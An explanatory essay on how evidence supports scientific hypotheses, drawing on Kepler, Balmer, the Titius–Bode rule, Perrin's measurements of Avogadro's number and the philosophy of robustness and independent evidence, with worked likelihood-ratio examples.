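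Stronger evidence for Kepler's third law came in 1687, when Isaac Newton showed that it follows from gravitation. For a circular orbit, setting the gravitational force equal to the force needed to keep the planet on its circle gives P² = 4π²a³/GM, where P is the orbital period, a is the orbit's radius, M is the mass of the Sun and G is the gravitational constant. The derivation also shows the law's limits. P²/a³ is the same only for bodies that orbit the same central mass, so Jupiter's moons have a different value from the planets, and the formula is slightly inaccurate for a planet whose mass is not negligible beside the Sun's. Uranus and Neptune, discovered in 1781 and 1846, both fit the law to within 0.1%.

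Kepler drew another conclusion from the same six planets, and it was wrong. In 1596 he proposed that there were exactly six because there are exactly five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron. If the solids are nested with a sphere between each pair, plus one inside and one outside the whole set, the six spheres give the relative sizes of the orbits. Kepler could choose among 120 nesting orders, so the theory had some flexibility even though it seems to have no adjustable numbers. The orders give 30 different sets of distances, because two pairs of solids have the same proportions. Even with this choice, the distances did not match Copernicus's figures exactly, which led Kepler to doubt the figures. A seventh planet was later discovered, so there was no set of exactly six for the theory to explain.

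### Balmer's four lines

Hydrogen gas emits light only at certain wavelengths, which appear as separate lines when a prism spreads the light out. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, published a formula for them. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, he at first knew only Anders Ångström's measurements of four lines. Balmer found that he could get all four by multiplying one number, h = 3645.6, by 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. The fractions look unrelated, but 4/3 equals 16/12 and 9/8 equals 36/32. The numerators are then 3², 4², 5² and 6², and each denominator is smaller than its numerator by 4:

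wavelength = h · m²/(m² − 4), with m = 3, 4, 5, 6, …

The table gives wavelengths in ten-millionths of a millimetre. Balmer used the first four lines to find the formula, then compared it with the measurements by Hermann Vogel and William Huggins.

| m | Formula | Ångström | Vogel | Huggins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 | | |
| 4 | 4860.8 | 4860.74 | | |
| 5 | 4340 | 4340.1 | | |
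| 6 | 4101.3 | 4101.2 | | |
| 7 | 3969.65 | | 3969 | |
| 8 | 3888.64 | | 3887 | 3887.5 |
| 9 | 3834.98 | | 3834 | 3834 |
| 10 | 3797.5 | | 3795 | 3795 |
| 11 | 3770.2 | | 3769 | 3767.5 |

Balmer's formula matches the first four hydrogen lines to within one part in 40,000. Balmer then calculated where a fifth line should be, but knew of no line there. He supposed that either the temperature was wrong for producing it or the formula did not apply generally. His colleague Eduard Hagenbach told him that Vogel and Huggins had measured many more lines, and Hagenbach compared those measurements with the formula. Although the measurements already existed, Balmer hadn't used them to build the formula, so they could have shown it to be wrong.

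The new lines fit the formula less closely than the old ones, and every new measurement is below the formula's value, by up to 0.07%. Balmer attributed this consistent gap to differences between observers, though it could also mean that the formula was slightly wrong. His table supports his explanation, because the published values for the first line alone differed by about 0.09%.

Balmer was more cautious than Kepler. He wrote that only observation could settle whether the formula held for lines further into the ultraviolet or gradually gave way to some other relation. He also suggested a more general formula, h · m²/(m² − n²), in which n = 2 gives the known series, and noted that no one had seen lines for n = 3 or 4. Such lines were found later, and the magazine Spectroscopy dates the discovery of the series for n = 4 to 1922 and for n = 5 to 1924. But Balmer's general formula gets their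 wavelengths wrong. With n = 3 and m = 4 it gives 8,333, whereas physicists found the line at about 18,750. Johannes Rydberg's formula of 1888 gives the right value because it also multiplies the constant by n²/4. That factor equals 1 for every line Balmer had, so he could not have found it from his data. Niels Bohr first explained the formula in 1913, with an early quantum theory of the atom.

### The Titius–Bode rule

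In 1766 Johann Titius added a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun to a book he was translating, and Johann Bode repeated it in 1772. In astronomical units, the rule gives the distance as a = 0.4 + 0.3 · 2ⁿ.

| n | Body | Rule | Actual distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| 0 | Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| 1 | Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
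| 3 | Ceres (found 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| 4 | Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0 |
| 5 | Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 | +4% |
| 6 | Uranus (found 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 | +2% |
| 7 | Neptune (found 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 | +29% |

The rule uses three adjustable numbers, 0.4, 0.3 and 2, to fit the six planets that Titius and Bode knew. It also leaves n = 3 empty and gives Mercury an n of minus infinity, which makes the second term zero. A count of parameters would miss both choices. Continuing the sequence inwards would give Mercury n = −1 and a distance of 0.55, far from the actual 0.39. Hayes and Tremaine (1997) point out in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* that the only reason for treating Mercury differently is that the rule fits better that way. Even with these adjustments, the rule misses Mars by 5%.

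Astronomers had good reason to take the rule more seriously after 1781. Uranus, discovered that year, was within 2% of the next distance in the sequence, and Bode urged his colleagues to look for a planet in the gap between Mars and Jupiter. In 1801 they found Ceres there, within about 1% of the expected distance. Both were new cases, discovered after Titius had written down the rule. But Neptune later turned out to be 8.7 astronomical units closer to the Sun than the rule predicted.

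One failure could outweigh two successes because Titius and Bode had stated no condition that would excuse Neptune. Someone could save the rule by leaving Neptune out, since Pluto's distance of 39.5 is close to the 38.8 predicted for Neptune. But nothing in the rule justifies excluding Neptune, and excluding it leads to no new prediction to check. Newton's theory had seemed to fail too when Uranus strayed from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where that planet should be. Johann Galle found Neptune within 1° of that position the night he received Le Verrier's letter. Le Verrier had also added an assumption to save a theory, but astronomers could test his within hours by looking for the planet.

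Adding parameters did not help the rule much either. In 1913 the Oxford astronomer Mary Blagg found that the distances fit better if each is about 1.73 times the one before, with a correction that varies along the sequence. She drew the correction as a curve through the known distances, so it was bound to match them. Forty years later, Archie Roy reported that all six planets and moons discovered since 1913 in the systems she had studied fitted her formula closely. But four of them shared places in the sequence with bodies she already knew. Only Pluto and Uranus's moon Miranda were in new places, and the formula missed each by about 6%.

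### When passing a test counts

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo argues in *Severe Testing* (2025) that data are evidence for a hypothesis only if they agree with it and would probably have agreed less well if it were false. The severity of the test is the probability that the agreement would have been worse if the hypothesis were false. Passing a severe test is good evidence for a hypothesis, but passing a test it would probably have passed even if it were false adds little support. In *Sensitivity and Severity* (2023), Mayo adds a minimal requirement that people don't have evidence for a claim if they have done little or nothing that could have found a flaw in it.

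This helps to show how much evidence Uranus and Ceres provided for the Titius–Bode rule. Suppose the rule is false and each planet's distance from the Sun is merely roughly the same multiple of the one before. Someone who believed only this and expected one body between Mars and Jupiter would multiply those two planets' distances and take the square root, which gives 2.82 astronomical units. The rule gives almost the same distance, 2.8, so Ceres could not have favoured the rule over this simpler pattern. The gap also contains many asteroids at different distances. If astronomers had found Vesta first, at 2.36, the rule's prediction would have been 19% too high.

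Uranus was a harder test. From Mercury to Saturn, counting the gap between Mars and Jupiter as one place, the distances grow by an average factor of 1.71 per place. Continuing at that rate puts Uranus at 16.4 AU. The rule gave 19.6, much closer to the true figure of 19.2, so the planet's discovery in 1781 did give the rule some support. For Neptune, the average factor is more accurate than the rule. Multiplying Uranus's true distance by 1.71 gives 32.8 AU, which is 9% too far, while the rule's prediction is 29% too far.

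The severity of a test also depends on how the researcher arrived at the hypothesis. If a researcher tries twenty wrong formulas and each has an independent 5% chance of fitting by luck, the probability that at least one will fit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A fit found this way is poor evidence, although the published formula and data may look the same as if the researcher had tried only one formula. Stating the hypothesis before seeing the data prevents this selection.

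Balmer did not do that. He reached his formula gradually, and according to MacTutor, other investigators had looked for simple harmonic ratios between the lines before Arthur Schuster showed in 1881 that this approach was inadequate. But Balmer's formula fits so precisely that the match is unlikely to be a chance result of trying many formulas. Suppose that a wrong formula, once h has been set to match one line, is equally likely to put each of the other three anywhere within 5% of its true place. Its chance of getting one line right to within one part in 40,000 is 1 in 2,000, and its chance of getting all three right is about 1 in 8 billion, if these chances are independent. Someone who tried a million wrong formulas would still have only about 1 chance in 8,000 of finding one that matched this well. With a tolerance of 5%, which the Titius–Bode rule needs for Mars, all million formulas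 would pass.

Many statisticians reject part of Mayo's account. Under the likelihood principle, once the data are in, all their evidence is in the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. It doesn't matter when someone thought of the hypothesis. This view has some appeal, because the positions of the planets don't depend on what Titius was thinking. Mayo replies with a remark by the statistician George Barnard that there is always a rival hypothesis on which the data had to turn out exactly as they did, and no other hypothesis can have a higher likelihood than that one. A Bayesian can fairly answer that such a hypothesis was extremely improbable to begin with, but this answer works only if people actually give low initial probabilities to hypotheses built to fit the data.

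Mayo also objects that people usually compare a hypothesis with one particular rival rather than with every alternative. In an example she takes from her critics, a single white swan is strong evidence for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it does almost nothing to rule out 30% or 60%. But her own standard is hard to meet when nobody can list the alternatives. She treats severity as low whenever people can't estimate the relevant probabilities even roughly, and Kepler in 1619 could hardly have calculated how often a false relation would fit six planets so well.

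### Whether the rule reflects something real

How strongly the data favour the Titius–Bode rule depends on the rival hypothesis. Hayes and Tremaine recount that in 1969 I. J. Good compared the rule with planets scattered at random on a logarithmic scale and found a likelihood ratio between 300 and 700 in its favour. In 1971 Bradley Efron compared it with the hypothesis that the gaps between planets grow with distance from the Sun, and the ratio fell to 8 to 5. He also joked that fitting such a flexible curve to ten points with three exceptions takes a statistician to the limits of the field.

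Hayes and Tremaine thought Efron's rival had no physical basis and looked for one that did. Planets that come too close disturb each other's orbits, so in a system that lasts they must stay a minimum distance apart, which grows in proportion to their distance from the Sun. If planets were packed as tightly as this permits, each one's distance from the Sun would be a fixed multiple of the previous one's. Hayes and Tremaine generated 4,096 random systems of nine planets for each of several versions of the minimum distance, and fitted a curve of the form a + b·cⁱ to every system.

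When no gap was allowed, about 15% to 70% of the random systems fitted better than the real one, depending on the version and on how many planets the fit could ignore, so the solar system was not unusual. The solar system did much better than the average random system when every system could have one gap and ignore three planets. But Hayes and Tremaine considered this an unfair advantage, because people had originally chosen those exceptions to suit the solar system. They concluded that the rule reflects the tendency of stable planetary systems to be regularly spaced.

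Defenders of the rule think it reflects more than that. *Lecar's visual comparison method to assess the randomness of Bode's law* (2017) argues that a minimum distance is necessary but not sufficient to produce the spacing of the solar system. *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications* (2020) describes fits of the relation to 900 artificial systems of five to seven planets, with periods drawn from three distributions, and to real systems around other stars. The real systems that satisfied the relation did not look random, which the paper attributes to planets influencing one another. *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023) also compares real systems with 1,000 random ones. But it accepts Hayes and Tremaine's finding that more realistic random systems fit the rule about as well as the solar system does.

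These replies make it plausible that the even spacing has a physical cause, but they don't support the particular numbers 0.4, 0.3 and 2, which placed Neptune at 38.8. The formula can be wrong even if the regularity it describes has a real cause.

### Exponential or S-shaped growth

Growth that begins exponentially often slows as it approaches a limit. The simplest model of this is the logistic curve, the same S-shape that METR fits to success rates, but here it describes growth over time. If a quantity starts at L₀ and at first doubles in a time T, the two hypotheses are:

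exponential: E(t) = L₀ · 2^(t/T)

logistic: S(t) = K / (1 + (K/L₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/T))

The logistic formula has one more free parameter than the exponential, the ceiling K. Suppose the quantity starts at 1 and K is 1,000.

| Time in units of T | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic below exponential by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 3% |
| 7 | 128 | 113.6 | 11% |
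| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |

Dividing one formula by the other gives S/E = (1 − S/K)/(1 − L₀/K). When the starting value is tiny compared with the ceiling, the percentage by which the logistic curve falls below the exponential is almost the same as the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. The logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling after 6.8 doubling times and is then 10% below the exponential. With a doubling time of seven months, this takes about four years, and the logistic curve is only about one month behind. At half the ceiling, after almost ten doubling times, it is one doubling time behind.

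A 10% difference is easy to miss when measurements are imprecise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, for example, was eleven times the lower end. With uncertainty anything like that, an exponential curve would fit the first seven doublings well even if the true curve were logistic, so the good fit is not a severe test of the claim that growth has no nearby ceiling. The same data can be a severe test of how fast the quantity has grown so far. If it had doubled only every 2T, it would have reached about 11 by time 7 instead of 114, and even rough measurements would have shown the difference.

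Early data don't show where the ceiling is, either. With a ceiling of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the value at time 7 would be 126 instead of 114. Telling these apart takes measurements accurate to within a few percent. Yet the higher ceiling postpones the slowdown by 3.3 doubling times, or almost two years if each lasts seven months. A prediction of when a trend will level off, based on an S-shaped curve fitted to its early part, therefore has as little support as the assumption that it never will.

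This matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Suppose a forecaster at time 7 has the exact value, 113.6, and expects doubling to continue. The forecast for time 8 is 227, 11% higher than the true 204. The forecast for time 11 is 1,818, which is 2.7 times the true value of 672 and far above the ceiling. The forecaster could have foreseen this from the record up to time 7 only if the measurements were accurate enough to show that growth had already slowed by about a tenth.

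Knowing the mechanism might reveal the ceiling, as knowing the height of the rim does for the bath. Forecasters who don't know the mechanism can still use later measurements to test their forecast if they state beforehand which results would contradict it. Someone who extended the original exponential curve and allowed an error of 10% would have to admit at time 8 that the forecast had failed, because the curve predicted 256 and the measured value was 204. Someone who allowed an error of a factor of two could claim success until time 10, when the quantity had already passed half its ceiling.

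## What independence means and how much agreement adds

Someone with only a few measurements of a quantity can take more of the same kind, or measure it another way and see whether the results agree. A result is robust if researchers find it again by methods that differ in relevant ways. In the best-known example, agreement between many methods helped convince nearly all physicists and chemists in the early twentieth century that atoms exist.

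### Thirteen routes to Avogadro's number

Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in one mole of a substance, such as 18 grams of water. Nobody could count molecules in 1900, and some scientists doubted that molecules existed. But if matter did consist of molecules in constant motion, scientists could calculate N from quantities they could measure.

The French physicist Jean Perrin did so with tiny grains of gamboge, a tree resin, suspended in a liquid. Gravity pulls the grains down while molecules of the liquid knock them about, so the grains thin out with height, as the air does. According to the molecular theory, the number of grains at height h is

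n(h) = n₀ · e^(−whN/(RT))

Here n₀ is the number at the bottom, w is a grain's weight after allowing for buoyancy, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. Perrin could measure everything in the formula except N, so he could calculate N by counting the grains at different heights. For example, if w were 10⁻¹⁶ newtons and the number of grains halved every 0.028 millimetres at 20°C, N would be about 6 × 10²³. The encyclopedia entry *Jean Baptiste Perrin* describes thousands of such observations, which showed the concentration falling exponentially with height, as the theory predicted.

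Coko, in *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers’ Stories*, counts thirteen procedures in Perrin's argument, including two more of Perrin's own, based on how far the grains drift and how much they rotate. Other routes to N used quite different phenomena. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, lists alpha decay, X-ray diffraction, electrochemistry and black-body radiation, which is the radiation an ideal hot object gives off. *Dissertation on Molecular Dimensions*, an account of Albert Einstein's doctoral work, reports that Einstein recalculated N as 6.56 × 10²³, close to the values from the kinetic theory of gases and from Max Planck's radiation formula, and that Jacques Bancelin got 7.0 × 10²³ by measuring the viscosity of emulsions. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³, so these two results were about 9% and 16% too high.

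If there were no molecules, there would be no reason to expect such different calculations to agree even to within a factor of a thousand. Suppose that each calculation could have given any value between 10²⁰ and 10²⁶, with equal chances on a logarithmic scale. A second result would then have about 1 chance in 38 of being within a factor of 1.2 of the first. If the results were independent, the chance of twelve further results all being that close to the first would be about 1 in 10¹⁹. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon as saying that the agreement would be miraculous if matter did not consist of molecules and atoms.

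Van Fraassen's *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (2008) argues that this story distorts both what Perrin did and why it mattered. He thinks Perrin's work shows how a theory becomes empirically grounded, which happens when scientists find different ways to measure its theoretical quantities and the results agree. Each method of calculating N uses molecular theory to turn an observation into a value, so the results count as measurements of N only for someone who already accepts the theory, at least provisionally. On this view, Perrin completed the theory's connection with observation and did not need to settle whether molecules are real.

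Those who believe in molecules can reply that a false assumption shared by all thirteen calculations would not by itself make them give the same number. A shared assumption undermines agreement only if it would have produced that agreement even if the conclusion were wrong. This reply makes it hard to dismiss the agreement as a product of the shared assumption, but it does not refute van Fraassen's more general view that we can accept a theory as fitting the observations without believing in the unobservable things it describes.

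### When likelihood ratios multiply

The figure of 1 in 10¹⁹ comes from multiplying twelve probabilities, which is correct only if the results are independent. But good measurements of the same thing are usually correlated, because they all depend on what they measure. Stegenga and Menon mention an example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson, in which a newspaper and a radio station report the same baseball game. Someone who has heard the radio report can predict what the newspaper will say, even though the two may be separate sources. Someone who watched the game could predict the newspaper's report just as well without the radio.

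What matters is therefore conditional independence: once it is settled whether the hypothesis is true, one measurement's result says nothing further about another's. For a hypothesis H and two results E₁ and E₂, this requires two equations, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) · P(E₂ | H)

P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = P(E₁ | not H) · P(E₂ | not H)

Dividing the top equation by the bottom one shows that the likelihood ratio for both results together equals the ratio for E₁ times the ratio for E₂. If each result favours H, both ratios are greater than 1, so together the results favour H more than either does alone.

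Suppose that an instrument reports an effect with probability 0.9 if the effect is real and 0.3 if it is not. One report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3. Two agreeing reports from conditionally independent instruments have a ratio of 9, and three have a ratio of 27. We multiply the prior odds that the effect is real by this ratio to get the new odds. Three reports would raise even odds to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%, but would raise a prior probability of 1% to only 21%.

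### How a shared error limits agreement

Now suppose a shared error could affect all the instruments at once. If the effect is unreal, there is a 0.2 chance that this error makes every instrument report it. Without that error, each instrument reports the effect with probability 0.125, independently of the rest. A single instrument still gives a false report with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, as before, so testing the instruments one at a time would not distinguish this case from the previous one. If the effect is real, each instrument still reports it independently with probability 0.9.

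The probability that n instruments all report an effect that isn't real is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125ⁿ. For two instruments this is 0.2125, so the likelihood ratio is 0.81/0.2125, or about 3.8.

| Agreeing reports | Ratio if independent | Ratio with the possible shared error | Probability from even odds, with the shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 9 | 3.8 | 79% |
| 3 | 27 | 3.6 | 78% |
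| 4 | 81 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 5 | 243 | 2.95 | 75% |

The second agreeing report adds a little support for the effect, but the third and each later one reduce it. If the effect isn't real and two instruments have reported it anyway, the probability that the shared error is responsible is 0.2/0.2125, or 94%, so a third instrument has about a 95% chance of reporting it too. If the effect is real, that chance is only 90%, because a working instrument sometimes misses. Five agreeing reports provide slightly less support than one, and sixteen are evidence against the effect.

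How far the ratio falls depends on when the shared error can occur. If the error also had a 0.2 chance of occurring when the effect is real, and each instrument's total chance of reporting a real effect were still 0.9, the ratio would also peak at about 3.8, but would then fall towards 1 and never below it. In either case, the ratio can't exceed 5, however many instruments there are and however reliably they detect a real effect. This is because a 0.2 chance that a shared error makes every instrument report an unreal effect puts the probability of complete agreement in that case at 0.2 or more. The probability of complete agreement on a real effect is at most 1, so the ratio is at most 1/0.2 = 5.

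### The effective number

For measurements that give a number, there is a simple way to work out how much correlation costs. Suppose that n measurements have errors with the same standard deviation σ, and that every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. If we average the measurements, the variance of the average is

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

If the errors were uncorrelated, averaging m measurements would give a variance of σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

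m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This m is the effective number, the number of fully independent measurements that would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand.

| Correlation of errors | 2 measurements | 5 | 10 | 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Five measurements whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 2. The limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, because averaging cancels the part of the error that differs between measurements but not the part they share.

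Independent measurements must have uncorrelated errors, though their readings can be correlated. If five good scales weigh many different parcels, their readings will be highly correlated because heavy parcels are heavy on every scale.

Close agreement between measurements can also make it hard to notice that their errors are correlated. Suppose five scales weigh one parcel, and each has an error with a standard deviation of 10 grams. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 4.5 grams. If the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.5, the average's standard deviation rises to 7.7 grams, but the readings are closer together, with a typical spread of 7.1 grams instead of 10. Someone who assumed independence and used that spread to estimate the average's standard deviation would get 3.2 grams, less than half the true figure. To find the correlation, researchers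 need more than the agreement between readings, such as parcels of known weight or knowledge of how the scales work.

Adding another measurement of the same kind never lowers the effective number, but it did lower the likelihood ratio in the instrument example. The formula treats the correlation as known, whereas in the example nobody knew whether the shared error had occurred, and each further agreement made that error more probable.

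### Why different instruments may not be independent

Researchers who want independent evidence usually look for methods that use different materials, instruments or theories. The philosopher Ian Hacking saw a reason to trust what several kinds of microscope show in the fact that their physical processes have almost nothing in common. Stegenga and Menon call this kind of difference between methods ontic independence and show that it does not guarantee conditional independence.

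In their example, a detective is investigating a murder, and half the suspects come from La Jolla, a district of San Diego. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. With 100 suspects, their percentages give these numbers:

| Suspects | Blond and type A | Blond only | Type A only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from La Jolla | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 from elsewhere | 20 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

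Thirty of the La Jolla suspects are blond, compared with 20 of the others, so the hair favours a murderer from La Jolla by 1.5 to 1. The blood favours one by the same ratio. If the detective multiplied the ratios, the two clues together would favour La Jolla by 2.25 to 1. But of the 30 suspects with both features, 20 come from elsewhere. The probability that the murderer is from La Jolla is 50% before the clues and 60% after either clue alone, but 33% after both.

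Examining a hair and testing blood are quite different techniques, and neither gives a wrong result in the example. The problem arises because hair colour and blood type are related differently in the two groups. Someone could object that the clues are therefore not independent, even in the ontic sense. Stegenga and Menon reply that amending the definition in this way, by considering how the evidence relates to a particular hypothesis, makes it more like conditional independence. They admit that the example is contrived and do not claim that such cases are common in science.

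More often, different tests depend on one step. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacteria into another. They compared the substance's chemical composition, absorption of ultraviolet light, movement in an electric field and molecular weight with those of DNA. They also found that an enzyme that breaks down DNA inactivated the substance, while enzymes that break down proteins and RNA did not. However, all six tests used material isolated and purified in the same way. Critics suspected that a trace of protein was causing the transformation, and the chemical tests of the time could have missed as much as 5% protein. The hypothesis was right, but it was reasonable to object to counting the six tests as independent. In a similar case, other researchers wrongly concluded that bacteria contain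 an organelle, the mesosome, because a shared way of preparing samples made it appear.

Stegenga and Menon point out that real experiments nearly always share some theory, and that this is harmless if the theory is practically certain. Two telescopes that rely on the same laws of optics can still provide separate evidence about a star. Their chance of a shared error is close to zero, instead of the 0.2 in the instrument example.

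Even full conditional independence guarantees only that two results that each support a hypothesis will support it more together. The increase may be small, and the guarantee alone does not justify concluding that the hypothesis is true. Researchers must also know that the results are conditionally independent, which Stegenga and Menon consider a lot to ask in complicated cases.

### Ruling out rival explanations

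William Wimsatt, a philosopher of science, gave an argument for using several methods. If each of n methods has a probability p of misleading us, and they fail independently, then the probability that all of them mislead us is pⁿ. For three methods that each mislead us 30% of the time, that is 2.7%.

Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that it describes how scientists use different methods. His main example is Brownian motion, the constant, irregular movement of tiny particles in a liquid. Robert Brown saw it in 1827 in pollen from one kind of wildflower, then in other pollen, other organic matter and finally inorganic particles. These experiments used much the same equipment and liquid, so an undetected current in the water could have misled Brown in all of them. Yet Perrin and others rightly cited their variety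 as support for the idea that molecules cause the motion.

In Schupbach's view, a new method helps when it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier results. For example, one kind of pollen might have moved because its grains had an unusual shape, but other kinds of pollen moved too. The motion might still have come from a life force in pollen, but inorganic dust also moved. According to a text by Perrin in Le Moyne College's *Jean Perrin (1870-1942)*, the priest Joseph Delsaulx had argued by about 1880 that such a general phenomenon should be caused by a general property of matter.

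Changing one part of an experiment can matter more than repeating it many times, as some invented probabilities show. Suppose that, after the first experiments with pollen, we give molecular motion a probability of 20%, a life force 50% and currents in the water 30%. All three explanations predict that another kind of pollen will move, so seeing it move leaves the probabilities unchanged. If inorganic dust also moves, the life force is ruled out, molecular motion rises to 40% and currents rise to 60%. If the motion continues in a sealed container with no currents, molecular motion rises to 100%, but only because the list contained no other explanations. Schupbach acknowledges that real lists are seldom complete and that his proposal needs to allow for explanations nobody has thought of.

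His approach also helps with the shared error in the instrument example. After four agreeing reports, the likelihood ratio was 3.3, and agreement from a fifth instrument of the same kind would lower it to 2.95. If the fifth instrument were instead not subject to the shared error and had independent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, its agreement would triple the ratio to 9.8. It could be far more useful than another instrument of the same kind without being more accurate, because the others might be wrong for a reason that does not affect it.

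In 2018 Schupbach turned this idea into formal conditions. The hypothesis and a rival must both explain the results so far, and they must compete as explanations. The hypothesis must make it very likely that the next method will also find the result, and the rival must make this very unlikely. If the next method does find the result, the hypothesis becomes more probable. He thought the conditions applied to theoretical models as well as experiments.

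Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's conditions fail for many sets of models. Suppose two models of an epidemic both predict that an intervention will eradicate a disease. Even if the intervention would work in the real world, that alone does not explain the models' predictions. The explanation must add that both models are adequate for this question, and not merely by luck. Harris considers models that make incompatible assumptions about the world. If those assumptions matter to the result, at most one of the models can be adequate in this way, so the explanation cannot be true. If they don't matter, the models were bound to agree, and no rival explanation predicts that they would disagree. Schupbach's conditions fail in both cases. Harris concludes that they also fail when researchers do not know which case they are in, which she thinks is common with climate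 models.

Harris argues that agreement between such models can still have some value. She imagines a room in which exactly one person witnessed a murder and the others can only guess. As more people name the same suspect, it becomes more likely that the witness is among them, even though at most one of them saw the murder. Suppose there are five people and five suspects, the witness is truthful and the others guess at random. The likelihood ratio in favour of a suspect's guilt is then 2.25 if one person names that suspect, 4.3 if two do and 8.5 if three do. Applying this reasoning to models requires some grounds for thinking that the set is likely to include an adequate one, and Harris notes that researchers may not know how well their models cover the possibilities.

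### Whether agreement is worth seeking

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, denies that reaching the same result by different methods has any advantage. He argues that conditional independence is too easy to achieve. If the effect is real, a slightly altered repeat of an experiment is as likely to detect it whether or not the original did. A scientist could then make a result as certain as it could be by repeating the experiment with trivial changes, which is absurd.

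This shows that independence when the hypothesis is true is not enough. But conditional independence also requires independence when the hypothesis is false, and trivial repetitions generally fail that requirement because they share the original experiment's faults. In the instrument example, the reports were fully independent if the effect was real, and only their dependence if it was not real weakened the evidence. Hudson himself says the problem comes from ignoring common causes unrelated to the truth. He also cites Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who found that when voters share such causes, a large group can be less reliable than one person. Similarly, the five agreeing instrument reports were weaker evidence than a single report.

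Hudson also challenges an example of Salmon's in which several witnesses report a taxi's licence plate number. If ten people agree on six letters and digits, they are certainly not all guessing. Salmon took this as strong evidence that they are right, even if none is especially reliable. Hudson supposes that the driver has a trick plate that displays a false number. The witnesses would agree just as well and all be wrong. Their agreement makes chance an implausible explanation, but it does not distinguish the true number from a false one that everybody saw.

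Hudson prefers to use different methods to find out different things and then check whether the findings fit together. Asking more people in the sixteenth century whether the Sun goes around the Earth would have produced more agreement on a mistake. Galileo's telescope showed that Jupiter has moons and Venus has phases, which were hard to reconcile with an Earth-centred universe. Hudson's advice is good, but findings about different properties can share an error too. If a chemist contaminates a sample, its colour, density and melting point may all fit the same wrong substance.

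Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, sees protection against mistaken assumptions as the main benefit of agreement. He distinguishes the strength of evidence, which is how strongly the data support a hypothesis, from the security of the claim that the data provide that support. The claim is insecure if one wrong assumption about the experiment would defeat it. Staley leaves open whether agreement between different methods makes evidence stronger than an equally precise result from one method. He argues that it can make the claim more secure, because a second method can check the assumptions behind the first or provide separate evidence in reserve. He compares these to an engineer using spare material to reinforce a bridge's existing supports or to build extra ones.

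Staley's example is the search for the top quark, an elementary particle, at Fermilab. In 1994 the team reported evidence from particle collisions in which they looked for traces of another particle, the bottom quark. One computer procedure picked out six collisions with these traces, and at least one of the team's two other procedures picked out five of the same six. This agreement would have meant little if the procedures tended to make the same mistakes, but in tests on collisions where the team could measure the rate of false identifications, the other procedures had repeated only about 20% of the main procedure's mistakes. If all six identifications had been mistakes, the team would have expected the other procedures to repeat about one of them, and the chance of five or more repetitions would have been only 0.16%, assuming each was independent.

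Staley calls this kind of check discriminant validation. It requires methods to disagree, or at least not to agree too often, when what they are meant to detect is absent. Suppose two particle detectors use different technology but stand behind the same shielding. If unwanted particles get through, both detectors may respond together. Researchers can discover this by keeping the target particles away from the detectors and seeing whether the joint signals continue. This directly tests for dependence when the hypothesis is false, which agreement on a positive result cannot reveal.

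Combining methods makes it safer to claim that there is some evidence, but it makes an exact figure based on all of them more vulnerable to error. The Fermilab team combined three searches and calculated that ordinary background events would produce so many candidates only about 0.26% of the time. If an assumption behind one search was wrong, the other two might still provide some evidence, but the 0.26% figure was correct only if the assumptions behind all three were correct.

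### When results disagree

The results discussed so far nearly all agree, but Stegenga (2009) argues that evidence from different methods is more often discordant, either because the results contradict each other or because they are hard to compare. For example, a laboratory experiment, an animal study and a survey of patients may each measure something different, and scientists need further assumptions before they can treat the results as evidence about the same hypothesis.

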